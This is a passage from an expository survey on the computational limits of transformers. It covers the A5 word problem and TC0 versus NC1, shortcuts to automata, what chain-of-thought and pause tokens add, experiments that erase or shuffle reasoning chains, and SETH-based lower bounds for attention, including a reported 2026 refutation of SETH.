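The matrix multiplication paper also proves that a certain kind of network needs more than linear size to solve element distinctness, the problem of checking whether all items in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the computer-checked proof and connected it to ordinary circuits with two-input gates. The bound can't separate the classes in the A5 question, because element distinctness is itself in TC0. A constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can solve it by comparing all pairs of items at once.

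The limit on A5 therefore still depends on an unproved assumption, though not on one that the recent results have refuted.

### Groups whose products reduce to counting

The number of elements in a group doesn't determine how hard its word problem is. The cyclic group Z60 has 60 elements, as A5 does, but they can be numbered 0 to 59 so that multiplying them means adding their numbers and taking the remainder after division by 60. The order of the items doesn't matter, so one wide sum is enough, and threshold gates can compute it in constant depth. Parity is the same problem with 2 in place of 60.

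Some groups in which order matters also reduce to counting. Consider a piece on a circular track with two instructions, "step forward" and "turn round". Given the list step, step, turn, step, turn, step, a circuit can work out the piece's net movement without following it move by move. It first counts, for every step at once, how many turns come before it, which gives 0, 0, 1 and 2. It then adds up the steps, counting each one as +1 after an even number of turns and −1 after an odd number, so the total is 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2. These two rounds of counting are enough for a list of any length.

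Groups that break up into commutative layers in this way are called solvable, and a fixed number of rounds is enough for each one. A5 is the smallest group that isn't solvable.

Training does not always find these methods. He and colleagues trained small transformers to output the product without writing intermediate steps. On lists of 128 elements, the networks still solved Z60 but were right only a quarter of the time on A4 × Z5, a solvable group that also has 60 elements. A network would get the same score by computing the part of the product that doesn't depend on order and guessing among the four remaining possibilities. The networks didn't learn the shallow circuit that exists for computing the rest.

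### Shortcuts to automata

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) extends this analysis from groups to semiautomata, machines with a finite number of states whose next state depends only on the current state and the next input. A transformer with one layer per input could follow such a machine step by step. The paper calls a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of inputs T. It also requires at most polynomial width, which excludes giant lookup tables.

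"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every semiautomaton has a shortcut with depth proportional to log T, where T is the number of inputs. Each input acts as a function from old states to new ones, and the network combines these functions in pairs, as in the example with eight permutations. It can do this without computing the intermediate states, and the functions don't have to be reversible.

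Solvable semiautomata, which contain no group like A5, even have shortcuts whose depth doesn't depend on T. The proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which decomposes them into counters that wrap around and memory cells that inputs can overwrite. One layer can simulate either kind of part. The general construction can be impractically large, because the bound on its width grows doubly exponentially with the number of states. Particular machines can have much smaller shortcuts. For example, two layers can simulate a piece that moves left and right along a line and stops at the ends, whatever the length of the line. For non-solvable semiautomata, a constant-depth shortcut of polynomial width exists only if TC0 = NC1.

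Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using random sequences of 100 inputs labelled with the correct state at every position. For each semiautomaton, including those built on A5 and on the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, the best network was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences. The networks saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they can't have memorised the answers.

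The success on A5 doesn't conflict with the theorem, because multiplying 100 permutations in pairs takes only seven rounds. But the figures come from the best of 20 training runs, and training was unstable: accuracy sometimes fell as training continued.

The learned shortcuts were also fragile. On parity, the networks made more errors when the share of 1s moved away from the 50 percent they had trained on, possibly because they count the 1s and then recall whether that total is odd, which fails for totals they rarely saw. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a stored state one input at a time, remained perfectly accurate in both tests. The automaton that a transformer appears to have learned may therefore predict its outputs well on typical inputs but poorly on unusual ones.

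### How many layers a given length takes

The construction by Liu and colleagues needs different weights for different input lengths. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removes this requirement. Its network repeats one block of eight layers log₂n times, rounded up, for an input of n items, and then applies nine final layers. A list of 1,000 items therefore takes 89 layers. With suitable fixed weights, such a network can recognise any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. The word problem of A5 reduces to recognising a regular language.

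If the layers don't have to repeat, 4⌈log₂n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n items, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 45 layers for 1,000 items. The formula also guarantees that 32 layers can handle up to 64 items and 80 layers up to 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which follow only if you leave out the rounding.

To see what training achieves, Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists from A5, with up to 1,024 items each. For every depth they recorded the longest list that the best network could multiply with at least 95 percent accuracy. A straight line fits the results well (r² = 0.93):

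number of layers = 4.8 · log₂(length) − 15.8

Doubling the length of the list takes about five more layers. By this line, 6 layers can handle about 23 items and 24 layers about 313. The line can't hold for very short lists, since it gives a negative number of layers for eight items.

Widening the network helps far less. Doubling the length of the vectors in a six-layer network let it solve lists only about seven items longer. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need vectors with hundreds of trillions of entries to match the 24-layer one. This is an extrapolation from widths of 128 to 1,024, but it agrees with a theorem in the same paper that a network with fixed depth and polynomially growing width stays in TC0.

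The number of layers needed depends on the training. In the experiments by He and colleagues, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers tracked the running product for about 8, 30 and 110 items, which is considerably more per layer. In both sets of experiments, deeper networks could handle longer lists, but there was a limit at each depth.

These constructions also use resources other than depth. Merrill and Sabharwal show that 2⌈log₂n⌉ + 18 layers can determine whether a path connects two points in a network of n points, so 80 layers are enough for about two billion points. Each round of the construction doubles the length of the paths it covers by checking whether two shorter paths meet at some middle point. But the construction needs n³ blank padding tokens, one for every combination of start, middle and end, or about 10²⁸ tokens for two billion points.

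### Composing functions with too few layers

All the limits on A5 depend on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 are different. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit without any such assumption, but for a different task and for networks that, like language models, use no information from later positions.

The input consists of L lookup tables followed by a starting value and a query. The network has to look up the starting value in one table, use the result and part of the query to choose an entry in the next table, and so on. The tables are in reverse order, so the one needed last comes first. The network can't use the query at that table's positions, because the query comes later in the input. Later positions can use information from the table, but the tables get much shorter along the input, so these positions have too little room for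 a summary that would work for every possible query.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a proof by treating each layer as a round of messages between the owners of the tables. If a network is too small, they can construct inputs that have different answers but produce the same messages at the final position, so the network must get at least one wrong.

A network with L layers fails at the task if the number of heads times the vector length per head times the bits per number is at most n raised to the power 1/2⁴ᴸ. A network with L + 1 layers can solve it even if its size grows only like a power of log n.

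The bound rules out nothing at realistic sizes. For a two-layer network with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the product of these three figures is 65,536. The power for two layers is 1/256, so the theorem applies only to inputs of at least 65,536²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10¹²³³. The result does show that a single extra layer can make a large difference as inputs grow.

The lower bound also doesn't separate TC0 from NC1. For any fixed L, a transformer with L + 1 layers performs the task, so the task is in TC0. The proof relies on each position being unable to draw on later ones. If all positions can draw on each other, about log L layers are enough, and proving comparable lower bounds for such networks would require a breakthrough in circuit theory.

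### Imitating a process and predicting a pass

Both kinds of result concern which computations a pass can reproduce. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a pass of fixed depth can't compute the product of an arbitrarily long sequence of permutations in A5. The theorem doesn't establish whether the pass itself can be predicted with less computation than running it.

The shortcuts that Liu and colleagues study reduce depth but not total work. Changing one permutation in a list always changes the product, so any exact method has to read the whole list. The step-by-step method does this with one table lookup per additional item, while a transformer that gets the same answer in fewer steps does far more work.

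Because of this, multiplying the permutations one by one can predict the parallel network's output with far less computation than running it. A 24-layer network with vectors of length 512, like the deepest ones that Merrill and Sabharwal trained, has about 75 million parameters if its layers have the usual proportions, so a pass over 100 permutations takes about 15 billion operations. According to the fitted line, such a network is at least 95 percent accurate on lists of up to about 300 permutations. Multiplying the 100 permutations in order therefore gives the network's answer on most random lists, with 99 table lookups. This takes more steps in sequence than the network has layers, but less than a millionth of the work. The saving grows with the length of the list, because a network needs more layers to multiply longer lists, while multiplying in order takes only one more lookup per additional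 item.

Lists of 1,000 permutations would be beyond the same network's range, so the true product would no longer predict its output. If the network had fallen to chance, its average accuracy would still be easy to predict, since it would be right on about one list in 60. But the theorem doesn't determine how hard it is to predict which wrong permutation the network gives for a particular list. The theorem allows a network that answers 12345 to every list of more than 300 items, whose output a predictor could give after checking only the length. It also allows a network whose errors depend irregularly on every item in the list.

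## The same transformer with written intermediate steps

A transformer that fails on a list of 1,000 permutations in one pass can still multiply them over about 1,000 passes if it writes down the running product after each one. Researchers call written intermediate steps like these a chain of thought. For the eight permutations from the previous section, the chain is the right-hand column:

| Step | Next permutation | Product written |
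| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23451 | 23451 |
| 2 | 21435 | 14352 |
| 3 | 23145 | 24153 |
| 4 | 12453 | 25134 |
| 5 | 13254 | 34125 |
| 6 | 51234 | 23514 |
| 7 | 32154 | 21435 |
| 8 | 31245 | 13425 |

At step 5, attention fetches the last product the network wrote, 25134, and the fifth permutation in the list, 13254. The feed-forward layer looks up their product, 34125, and the network appends it to the input, where the next pass can read it. Each step does only one multiplication, so the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the list.

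Within one pass, each layer can use results only from earlier layers, so a calculation has to stop at the last layer. Writing a token carries the last layer's result back to the first layer of the next pass. With L layers and T written tokens, the serial depth is therefore about T × L layers. For 24 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 24,000 layers in sequence instead of 24. If the network keeps the keys and values it has already computed, a written token takes about as much work as an input token, so writing 1,000 products after reading 1,000 permutations only about doubles the total work.

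### What chains of different lengths can compute

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares transformers with Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write one cell of a tape at a time. If a Turing machine solves a problem in t steps, some transformer solves it by writing t tokens. A Turing machine can also simulate a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n. The simulation can be done in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, or alternatively with memory proportional to t + log n.

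Both results assume a fixed number of layers and log precision. The transformers that simulate Turing machines also need averaging attention, positions that attend only to earlier positions, not to themselves, and layers that can normalise part of a vector separately.

Such a transformer writes one token per machine step, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. It doesn't store the tape, so to find the symbol under the head, it computes the head's position from all the earlier moves, finds the most recent step at which the head was there, and reads the symbol written then.

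Attention averages the moves instead of adding them, so cell 3 appears as 3/5 after five steps but as 3/11 after eleven. Merrill and Sabharwal remove this mismatch by scaling the vector (3/5, 1/5, −3/5, −1/5) to length 1, which gives roughly (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22). Starting from 3/11 and 1/11 gives the same vector. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when the positions are equal, so attention can find the matching step.

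If the number of intermediate tokens can grow linearly with input length, a transformer can recognize every regular language, because it can write the state of the finite machine after each input symbol. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no single pass of fixed depth can recognize every regular language. A linear number of tokens is still not enough for every context-free language, the kind that describes nested syntax in programming languages, unless such languages can be parsed in about n² steps for an input of length n. The fastest general parsing method that Merrill and Sabharwal cite takes as long as multiplying two n-by-n matrices, and no known method multiplies them in about n² steps.

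With polynomially many tokens, transformers solve exactly the problems in P.

Very short chains add little. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer writing about log n tokens stays inside L, and they know of no specific problem on which so short a chain helps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, tighten the limit to TC0 for log-precision numbers without exponents. They use a circuit that checks every possible chain in parallel. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, and if each written token is 0 or 1, a chain of 10 tokens has 1,024 possible versions. The circuit has a branch for each version, which checks all ten tokens in parallel to see whether the transformer would have written each one after the tokens before it. Only one branch passes all ten checks, and the circuit outputs that branch's answer.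 The circuit is barely deeper than one pass, but it does about a thousand times as much work or more. For a chain of 1,000 tokens, it would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ branches.

Li and colleagues also prove that a transformer can run any circuit with T gates by writing roughly T tokens, one per gate. The position vector at each step contains the type of the next gate and the places of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, and the feed-forward step computes the gate's output. To compute (NOT x₁) AND x₂ with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate.

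This works even at constant precision, with vectors whose length is proportional to log n. The position vectors for different input lengths need not follow a common rule, so the result is non-uniform. At constant precision, the gain from a chain is proved, because no AC0 circuit family can compute parity but a chain can by writing out running parities. At log precision, the gain depends on TC0 being smaller than the class of all functions with polynomial-size circuits, which theorists believe but have not proved.

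| Written tokens | What the transformer can compute | Precision | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about log n | only problems in L | log | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| about log n | only problems in TC0 | log, without exponents | Li and colleagues |
| proportional to n | all regular languages, but only problems solvable in about n² steps | log | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P | log | Merrill and Sabharwal |
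| about T | everything that circuits with T gates compute | constant, non-uniform | Li and colleagues |

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, and experiments test whether training finds them. Li and colleagues trained three groups of small transformers to multiply permutations of five objects. They trained the first group to output only the answer, and the second to write the running products and read them back. The control group learned from the same running products, outputting one at each position, but could not read them back. Only the second group solved the task well.

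Rewarding correct final answers can also be enough to teach a transformer to write useful intermediate steps, according to *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). The transformer receives the links of two separate chains of points, in any order, and must find the end of the chain containing a given starting point. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can do this reliably in one pass, but a one-layer transformer can do it by writing down each point on the way. The paper proves that training a simplified one-layer network finds this method if enough examples start near the end of a chain. Without such examples, even exponentially long training leaves the network's behaviour almost unchanged.

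The same paper constructs a network that moves back and forth along the chain before reaching the end and also earns nearly the full reward. The length of a chain of thought therefore does not measure how many serial steps the task requires.

Imitating a Turing machine can be slow because its head has to travel along the tape. Sorting n items takes about n log n steps on an ordinary computer, which can access any memory cell directly, but up to about n² log n steps when a Turing machine imitates that computer. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction that avoids this slowdown. The chain records each memory change as an address and a value, and the network reads a cell by attending to the latest entry with that cell's address. For a program that runs in polynomial time, each instruction takes at most on the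 order of (log n)² tokens, or log n if the program doesn't multiply or divide. The network gets wider as the input and the chain get longer. The paper gets similar results with fixed width by passing vectors instead of tokens from step to step, or by adding a recurrent layer.

### Blank tokens and repeated layers

Blank tokens, which some papers call pause tokens, also lengthen the input, but the network can process them all in one pass. They add no serial depth, so a log-precision transformer with polynomially many of them stays in TC0.

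*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that transformers with constant precision and vectors of length proportional to log n can compute every function in AC0 with pause tokens, but not without them. This is because circuits of one fixed polynomial size, such as n⁵, can simulate every such transformer without pause tokens, and some functions in AC0 need larger circuits.

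That argument applies when the networks for different input lengths need not follow a common rule. For networks that must all be generated by one simple program, London and Kanade prove a weaker separation. It covers networks of a fixed depth with more than polynomially many pause tokens, such as 2^((log₂n)²) for an input of n tokens. When n is 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ pause tokens.

They also trained two-layer transformers on parity. The networks learned it with pause tokens and seemed unable to learn it without them. This result fits the theory because parity is in TC0, so computing it doesn't need more serial steps as the input grows.

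A network can also gain serial depth by repeating its layers, without writing intermediate steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows that log-precision transformers with polynomially many blank tokens and about log n repetitions compute exactly the functions in TC1, the class computed by threshold circuits with polynomial size and depth proportional to log n. This class contains NC1 and therefore the A5 task.

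The computational power of text diffusion models, which fill in or revise tokens over several rounds, depends on the number of rounds in much the same way. In *LED*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that a model that never revises a token stays within TC0 if it runs for about log n rounds, while polynomially many revisions of a constant number of tokens suffice for everything in NC1. They attribute the difference to the ability to revise. But their comparison also gives the revising model far more rounds, and an ordinary chain of written steps can multiply permutations from A5 without revising anything.

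### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues compare what a trained model can still do without its chain of thought against the ceiling of the task. The ceiling is the highest accuracy that constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can reach on inputs drawn from a given distribution. The circuits may use random bits, but the definition fixes their depth and the exponent of their size before the input length n grows, which excludes giant lookup tables.

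| Task | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling for long lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z60, or A4 × Z5, random lists | 1/60 | 1 |
| All 120 permutations of five objects, random lists | 1/120 | about 1/60 |
| A5, random lists | 1/60 | about 1/60 |
| A5, lists that almost always have at most three items other than the identity | depends on the lists | almost 1 |

The ceilings of about 1/60 depend on the slightly stronger form of TC0 ≠ NC1 described in the previous section. With all 120 permutations, a circuit can count the odd permutations in the list to find whether the product is even or odd, then guess among the 60 permutations that remain, which beats guessing among all 120. In the last row, a circuit can pick out the few items that move anything and multiply only those. Constant-depth circuits therefore get nearly every typical input in that row right, although the task is still too hard for them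 in the worst case.

Any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times, with only constant-depth processing in between, is itself a constant-depth circuit. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed the ceiling. He and colleagues derive three theorems from this, all of which hold however the model was trained:

- **Necessity.** Replacing the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as dots or a repetition of the question, lowers the accuracy to the ceiling or below. The passes that wrote the discarded chain no longer affect the answer, so only the last pass still counts.
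- **Depth.** No constant-depth procedure can write chains like those of a model that beats the ceiling. The average total variation distance between the two sets of chains, which is 0 if they have the same probabilities and 1 if they never overlap, is at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling.
- **Locality.** A constant-depth circuit can read the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does, because the model itself does this in one pass.

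The proof of the depth theorem replaces the model's chains with the imitator's. This lowers the accuracy by at most the distance between the two, and by the necessity theorem the resulting accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. For a model that is always right on random A5 lists, the distance is therefore at least about 1 − 1/60, or 0.98. The theorems also apply if the model passes vectors rather than tokens from one step to the next.

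### Small transformers with and without their chains

He and colleagues trained small transformers to write out the running products of random lists. Four-layer networks that wrote these chains were right on A5 at every length tested, up to 128 permutations. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as the 1.7 percent expected from guessing.

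Networks trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers still depended on their chains. On lists of 32 permutations, they were right 71 to 80 percent of the time with the chains and at most 1.9 percent without them.

Accuracy also fell to the guessing rate on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 1, so the theorem does not require the drop. A shallow circuit for the product exists, but the networks had learned only to take the answer from the chain.

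Another experiment shortened the chain by writing only every second running product, or every fourth, and so on. With every shortened chain, the network did no better than guessing. This failure too must come from training, because multiplying two or four permutations per step takes only a fixed number of layers. He and colleagues conjecture that a reliable chain for A5 must have length at least order n/log n, but they prove only that the number of serial steps must grow without limit.

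The effect of shuffling or cutting a chain is harder to interpret than the effect of erasing it. He et al. built two transformers that write identical chains, with the answer repeated many times at the end. One outputs the most frequent token and is still always right after a shuffle. The other first checks that the chain is in order and gives a fixed answer if it isn't, so shuffling reduces its accuracy to about chance. A drop in accuracy after shuffling may therefore reflect how a model processes its chain, even when the answer is still easy to find there.

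### Open reasoning models and mathematics problems

He and colleagues also gave the A5 task in words to Qwen3 models, which are open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each problem described an object that starts in one of 60 orientations and is then rotated several times. When the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the largest one correctly answered 62 percent of problems with lists of four rotations, 29 percent with eight and 4 percent with sixteen. When filler replaced the reasoning, no model exceeded 3 percent at any list length.

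Circuit depth can't explain the failure on four rotations, because multiplying them in pairs takes only two rounds. The drop was about as large on Z60 and A4 × Z5. He and colleagues had expected almost no drop on those two groups and report that they were wrong.

They tested Qwen3-32B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school competition. They let each model finish its chain of thought, edited the chain, and then made the model answer immediately.

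Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.52 to 0.60, depending on the model. The resulting accuracies ranged from 0.13 to 0.33, and the largest model scored highest. For Qwen3-32B, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 0.82 on AIME 2024 and by 0.69 on AIME 2025.

Other edits show how the models use a finished chain. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first part of its chain on AIME 2024, its accuracy closely followed how often that part already contained the correct answer:

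| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Correct answer present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| 75% | 0.600 | 0.683 |

Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045 in any of the four models. Shuffling the tokens of Qwen3-32B's chain lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain, even though the correct answer still appeared in a third or more of the shuffled chains. Models that the researchers trained further with reinforcement learning mostly showed the same pattern, whether they were rewarded for correct answers or at random.

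These losses show that the models rely heavily on their chains, but not that the problems need serial computation. The necessity theorem only limits how accurate a model can be without its chain. If that limit were 1 on a benchmark, the theorem would not require any loss, and a large loss would come from the model's habits, as on Z60. For example, counting marked items in a text is in TC0, yet replacing the chain with filler lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on such a task by 0.80 with sixteen items, compared with only 0.02 with four.

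Nobody knows the ceilings of MATH-500 and AIME, and it isn't clear how to define them, because a ceiling describes what happens as inputs grow and MATH-500 is a fixed list of problems. A shallow lookup circuit that stores the 500 answers would score 100 percent. To apply the theorem to mathematics, researchers would need families of problems that can grow without limit, with a known or conjectured ceiling for each family.

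### Predicting a whole chain

If a model uses written steps to solve a task that a single pass cannot, a predictor that reproduces those steps also needs serial steps, and their number must grow with the input. The predictor may need far fewer than the model. For 1,000 permutations from A5, a parallel predictor can compute all the running products in ten rounds. It multiplies each item by its left neighbour in the first round, then each result by the one two places to the left, then four, doubling the distance each round. This takes 8,977 multiplications instead of the 999 needed to compute the products in order, but only ten rounds instead of the 24,000 layers that a 24-layer transformer runs over 1,000 passes.

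A general method of this kind probably doesn't exist. Polynomially long chains can carry out any computation in P, so a method that reproduced them all with polynomial work and a number of rounds that grows like a power of log n could solve every problem in P within those limits. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in P can't be solved this way. Proving this would also show that TC0 and P differ, which Kolaitis and Sengupta list as an open question.

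The depth theorem does not limit how much total work prediction can save, and the savings can be as large as for a single pass. The four-layer networks use about 6 billion operations to read 128 permutations and write 128 products, while multiplying the permutations in order gives the same products with 127 table lookups.

The theorem also doesn't rule out rough predictions. It compares whole chains, so an imitator that always got one token in a thousand wrong would be at the maximum distance of 1. A constant-depth circuit could still predict a chain's length or most of its wording. As He and colleagues prove, formulaic passages that follow easily from the rest of the chain don't make the chain harder to imitate.

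Each token in the chain comes from a single pass, and that pass can be very easy to predict once the earlier tokens are known. On A5, one lookup gives the next token. A constant-depth circuit can therefore check a proposed chain by testing all its steps at once. No such circuit can produce the chain if TC0 and NC1 differ. He et al. point out that this way of checking fails for chains that leave out serial work between two steps, because the checker would have to redo that work.

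The pass that reads the finished chain also has constant depth, so the depth theorem gives no reason to expect that predicting it takes many serial steps. For the A5 networks, copying the last running product is enough to predict the output. In other models this pass may do more than copy, and the work needed to predict it depends on the weights, as it does for any single pass.

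## Attention and matrix multiplication: few steps, much work

A single attention head can take trillions of operations and still need only about thirty steps in sequence. How long it takes depends on how many processors share the work:

time on p processors ≤ work / p + depth

This follows from sorting the operations into levels, where each level uses only results from earlier ones. The number of levels is the serial depth. On p processors, a level with w operations takes w/p steps, rounded up, and the rounding adds less than one step per level. The tiny network from the first section has 47 operations and depth 9, so four processors finish it in at most 20 steps. They need at least 12, because each does only one operation per step.

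An attention head of width 128 has queries, keys and values with 128 entries each. On an input of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion pairs of tokens to compare. Each comparison takes 128 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 2.6 trillion operations. Averaging the values takes about as many again. In a language model, positions ignore later ones, which halves both totals. A comparison has depth 8, so a million processors would need about 2.6 million steps for the 2.6 trillion operations, plus at most 8 more because of the depth. As a threshold circuit, the head has constant depth, regardless of the number of tokens.

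The queries, keys and values that the head takes as input contain only 38.4 million numbers, so the comparisons alone take about 67,000 operations per number. A predictor that found the output without comparing every pair could therefore save a lot of computation, and the saving would grow with the length of the input.

### Near-linear attention for small scores

Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, give such a method for heads whose scores stay small. It relies on the fact that 1 + x + x²/2 is close to the exponential of x when x is near zero, and that a polynomial in a dot product is itself a dot product of longer vectors. If queries and keys have two entries each, the longer vector for a query is

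(1, q₁, q₂, q₁²/√2, q₁q₂, q₂²/√2)

and the one for a key has the same form. Their dot product is exactly 1 + x + x²/2, where x is the original score q₁k₁ + q₂k₂.

This allows the method to do the sums in a different order. It multiplies each key's long vector by that token's value and adds up the results over all tokens only once. Each query then uses this total rather than the individual keys, so the work is proportional to n instead of n².

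At width 128, the long vectors have 8,385 entries, and for 100,000 tokens the method takes about a twelfth of the usual work. The approximation is accurate to within about 3 percent for scores between −0.5 and 0.5, but for a score of 3 it gives 8.5 instead of 20.1. Adding a cubic term would improve the accuracy, but the vectors would then have 366,145 entries, more than the number of tokens, so the method would no longer save work.

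Alman and Song show that how well the idea works as n grows depends on the size of the entries. They let the width grow in proportion to log n and divide each dot product by the width, so entries of size at most B give scores of size at most B². If B grows more slowly than √log n, their algorithm takes n^(1+o(1)) operations, which is almost linear, with error as small as any chosen power of 1/n. If B is a large enough multiple of √log n, then under SETH there is some power of 1/n that is too small an error for any truly subquadratic algorithm to achieve, meaning any algorithm that takes n^(2−q) steps for a fixed q > 0.

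The change happens when scores reach about log n, because one token can then outweigh all the others. With 100,000 tokens, a token that scores 11.5 higher than the others gets about as much weight as the rest combined. The output may then depend on finding that one token.

Trained models often seem to fall in the hard case. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues report in *Support Basis* that the assumption of small entries rarely holds in practice.

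### From satisfiability to attention

The lower bound comes from a chain of reductions. Each one turns a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another, and the last problem in the chain is satisfiability. SETH is the hypothesis that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that satisfiability with k variables per clause can't be solved in 2^((1−ε)N) steps, where N is the number of variables.

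The first link leads to the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of n vectors of 0s and 1s, is there a pair, one from each list, that never has a 1 in the same place? Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, illustrates the link with the formula

(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁)

We split the variables into the x's and the y's. Each assignment to one half gives a vector with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. The assignment x = (0, 1) satisfies the second and third clauses, so its vector is (1, 0, 0). The assignment y = (1, 0) satisfies only the first, so its vector is (0, 1, 1). The two vectors are orthogonal, and together the assignments satisfy the formula. The assignment y = (0, 0) gives (1, 1, 0), which shares a 1 with (1, 0, 0) because neither assignment satisfies the first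 clause.

A formula with N variables gives lists of about 2^(N/2) vectors. Checking all pairs takes about 2^N steps, which is no faster than trying every assignment. An algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in n^1.9 steps, where n is the length of each list, would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95N) steps. If it did so for formulas with at most k literals per clause, for every k, SETH would be false.

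The next step is to show that even a very rough approximation of attention is enough to solve orthogonal vectors. In the simplest construction, the keys encode one list of vectors and the queries the other, scaled so that each score is −46 times the number of places where both vectors have a 1. Before the softmax divides by the total, an orthogonal pair has weight 1 and any other pair has weight at most e⁻⁴⁶. One extra key scores −23 with every query and has value 0, while all other keys have value 1. With 100,000 vectors in each list, a query's output is above 0.999 if some key is orthogonal to it, and at most about 0.00001 if none is.

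This construction needs entries that grow like log n. Alman and Song reduce this to √log n by starting from a different problem, finding an approximately closest pair of vectors. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2018 that this problem is hard under SETH. Close vectors produce the largest attention weights. The softmax divides each query's weights by their total, which could make the large ones hard to detect, so Alman and Song also modify the vectors to keep these totals roughly balanced.

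Their theorem rules out only very accurate approximations. In September 2026, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues extended the limit to coarse approximations in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*. If all values lie between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5. The paper proves, again under SETH, that no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error, even when entries are only of order √log n.

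They also allow one-time preparation, which matters for a predictor used many times. Even after spending polynomial time preparing the stored keys and values, an algorithm can't answer each new query in truly sublinear time with a useful guarantee. To see why, suppose that preparing m keys takes m³ steps, and that n keys are split into n^(2/3) groups of n^(1/3) keys. Preparing one group takes n steps, so preparing all of them takes n^(5/3), which is less than quadratic. If answering a query within each group then took truly sublinear time, running all n queries through every group would take truly subquadratic time.

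### After the refutation of SETH

OpenAI refuted the premise of these theorems in late October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For every fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula with k variables per clause is satisfiable, and counts its solutions, in time 2^(O(N·log log N/√log N)) times a polynomial. This exponent grows more slowly than N, so both ETH and SETH are false. Anthropic released its own proof shortly afterwards, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler ones.

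The advantage over exhaustive search may appear only at very large input sizes. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are binary, the exponent for a million variables is still 0.97N.

The new algorithm doesn't make attention faster. The reductions turn a fast attention algorithm into a fast satisfiability algorithm, and nobody has a reduction in the other direction. Fortnow says more generally that the consequences of ETH and SETH may be true even though the hypotheses are false.

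The orthogonal vectors conjecture, the middle of the chain, also still stands. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−ε) steps for vectors of length c·log n. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reports that the conjecture was still open in November and that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to speed the problem up. *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (2026), from the same month, still assumes it. Because the simple construction with the extra key starts from orthogonal vectors, the conjecture still gives a quadratic lower bound for heads with entries of order log n, even for rough approximation. For entries near √log n, Alman and Song, and Haverbeck and colleagues, assume SETH itself.

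The conjecture has less support than before, since SETH implied it. Zhou proposes another basis, a hypothesis about a special family of formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows. OpenAI's running time is stated for clauses of fixed length, so it doesn't refute that hypothesis. But Zhou's theorem needs vectors whose length grows faster than (log n)², so it doesn't by itself cover length c·log n.

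Another surviving hypothesis is too weak for this purpose. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the theory built on ETH can be rebuilt on the assumption that satisfiability can't be solved in 2^(N^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0. An algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in n^1.9 steps would give a satisfiability algorithm that takes 2^(0.95N) steps, which is too slow to contradict this assumption.

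### 3SUM, shortest paths and attention over triples

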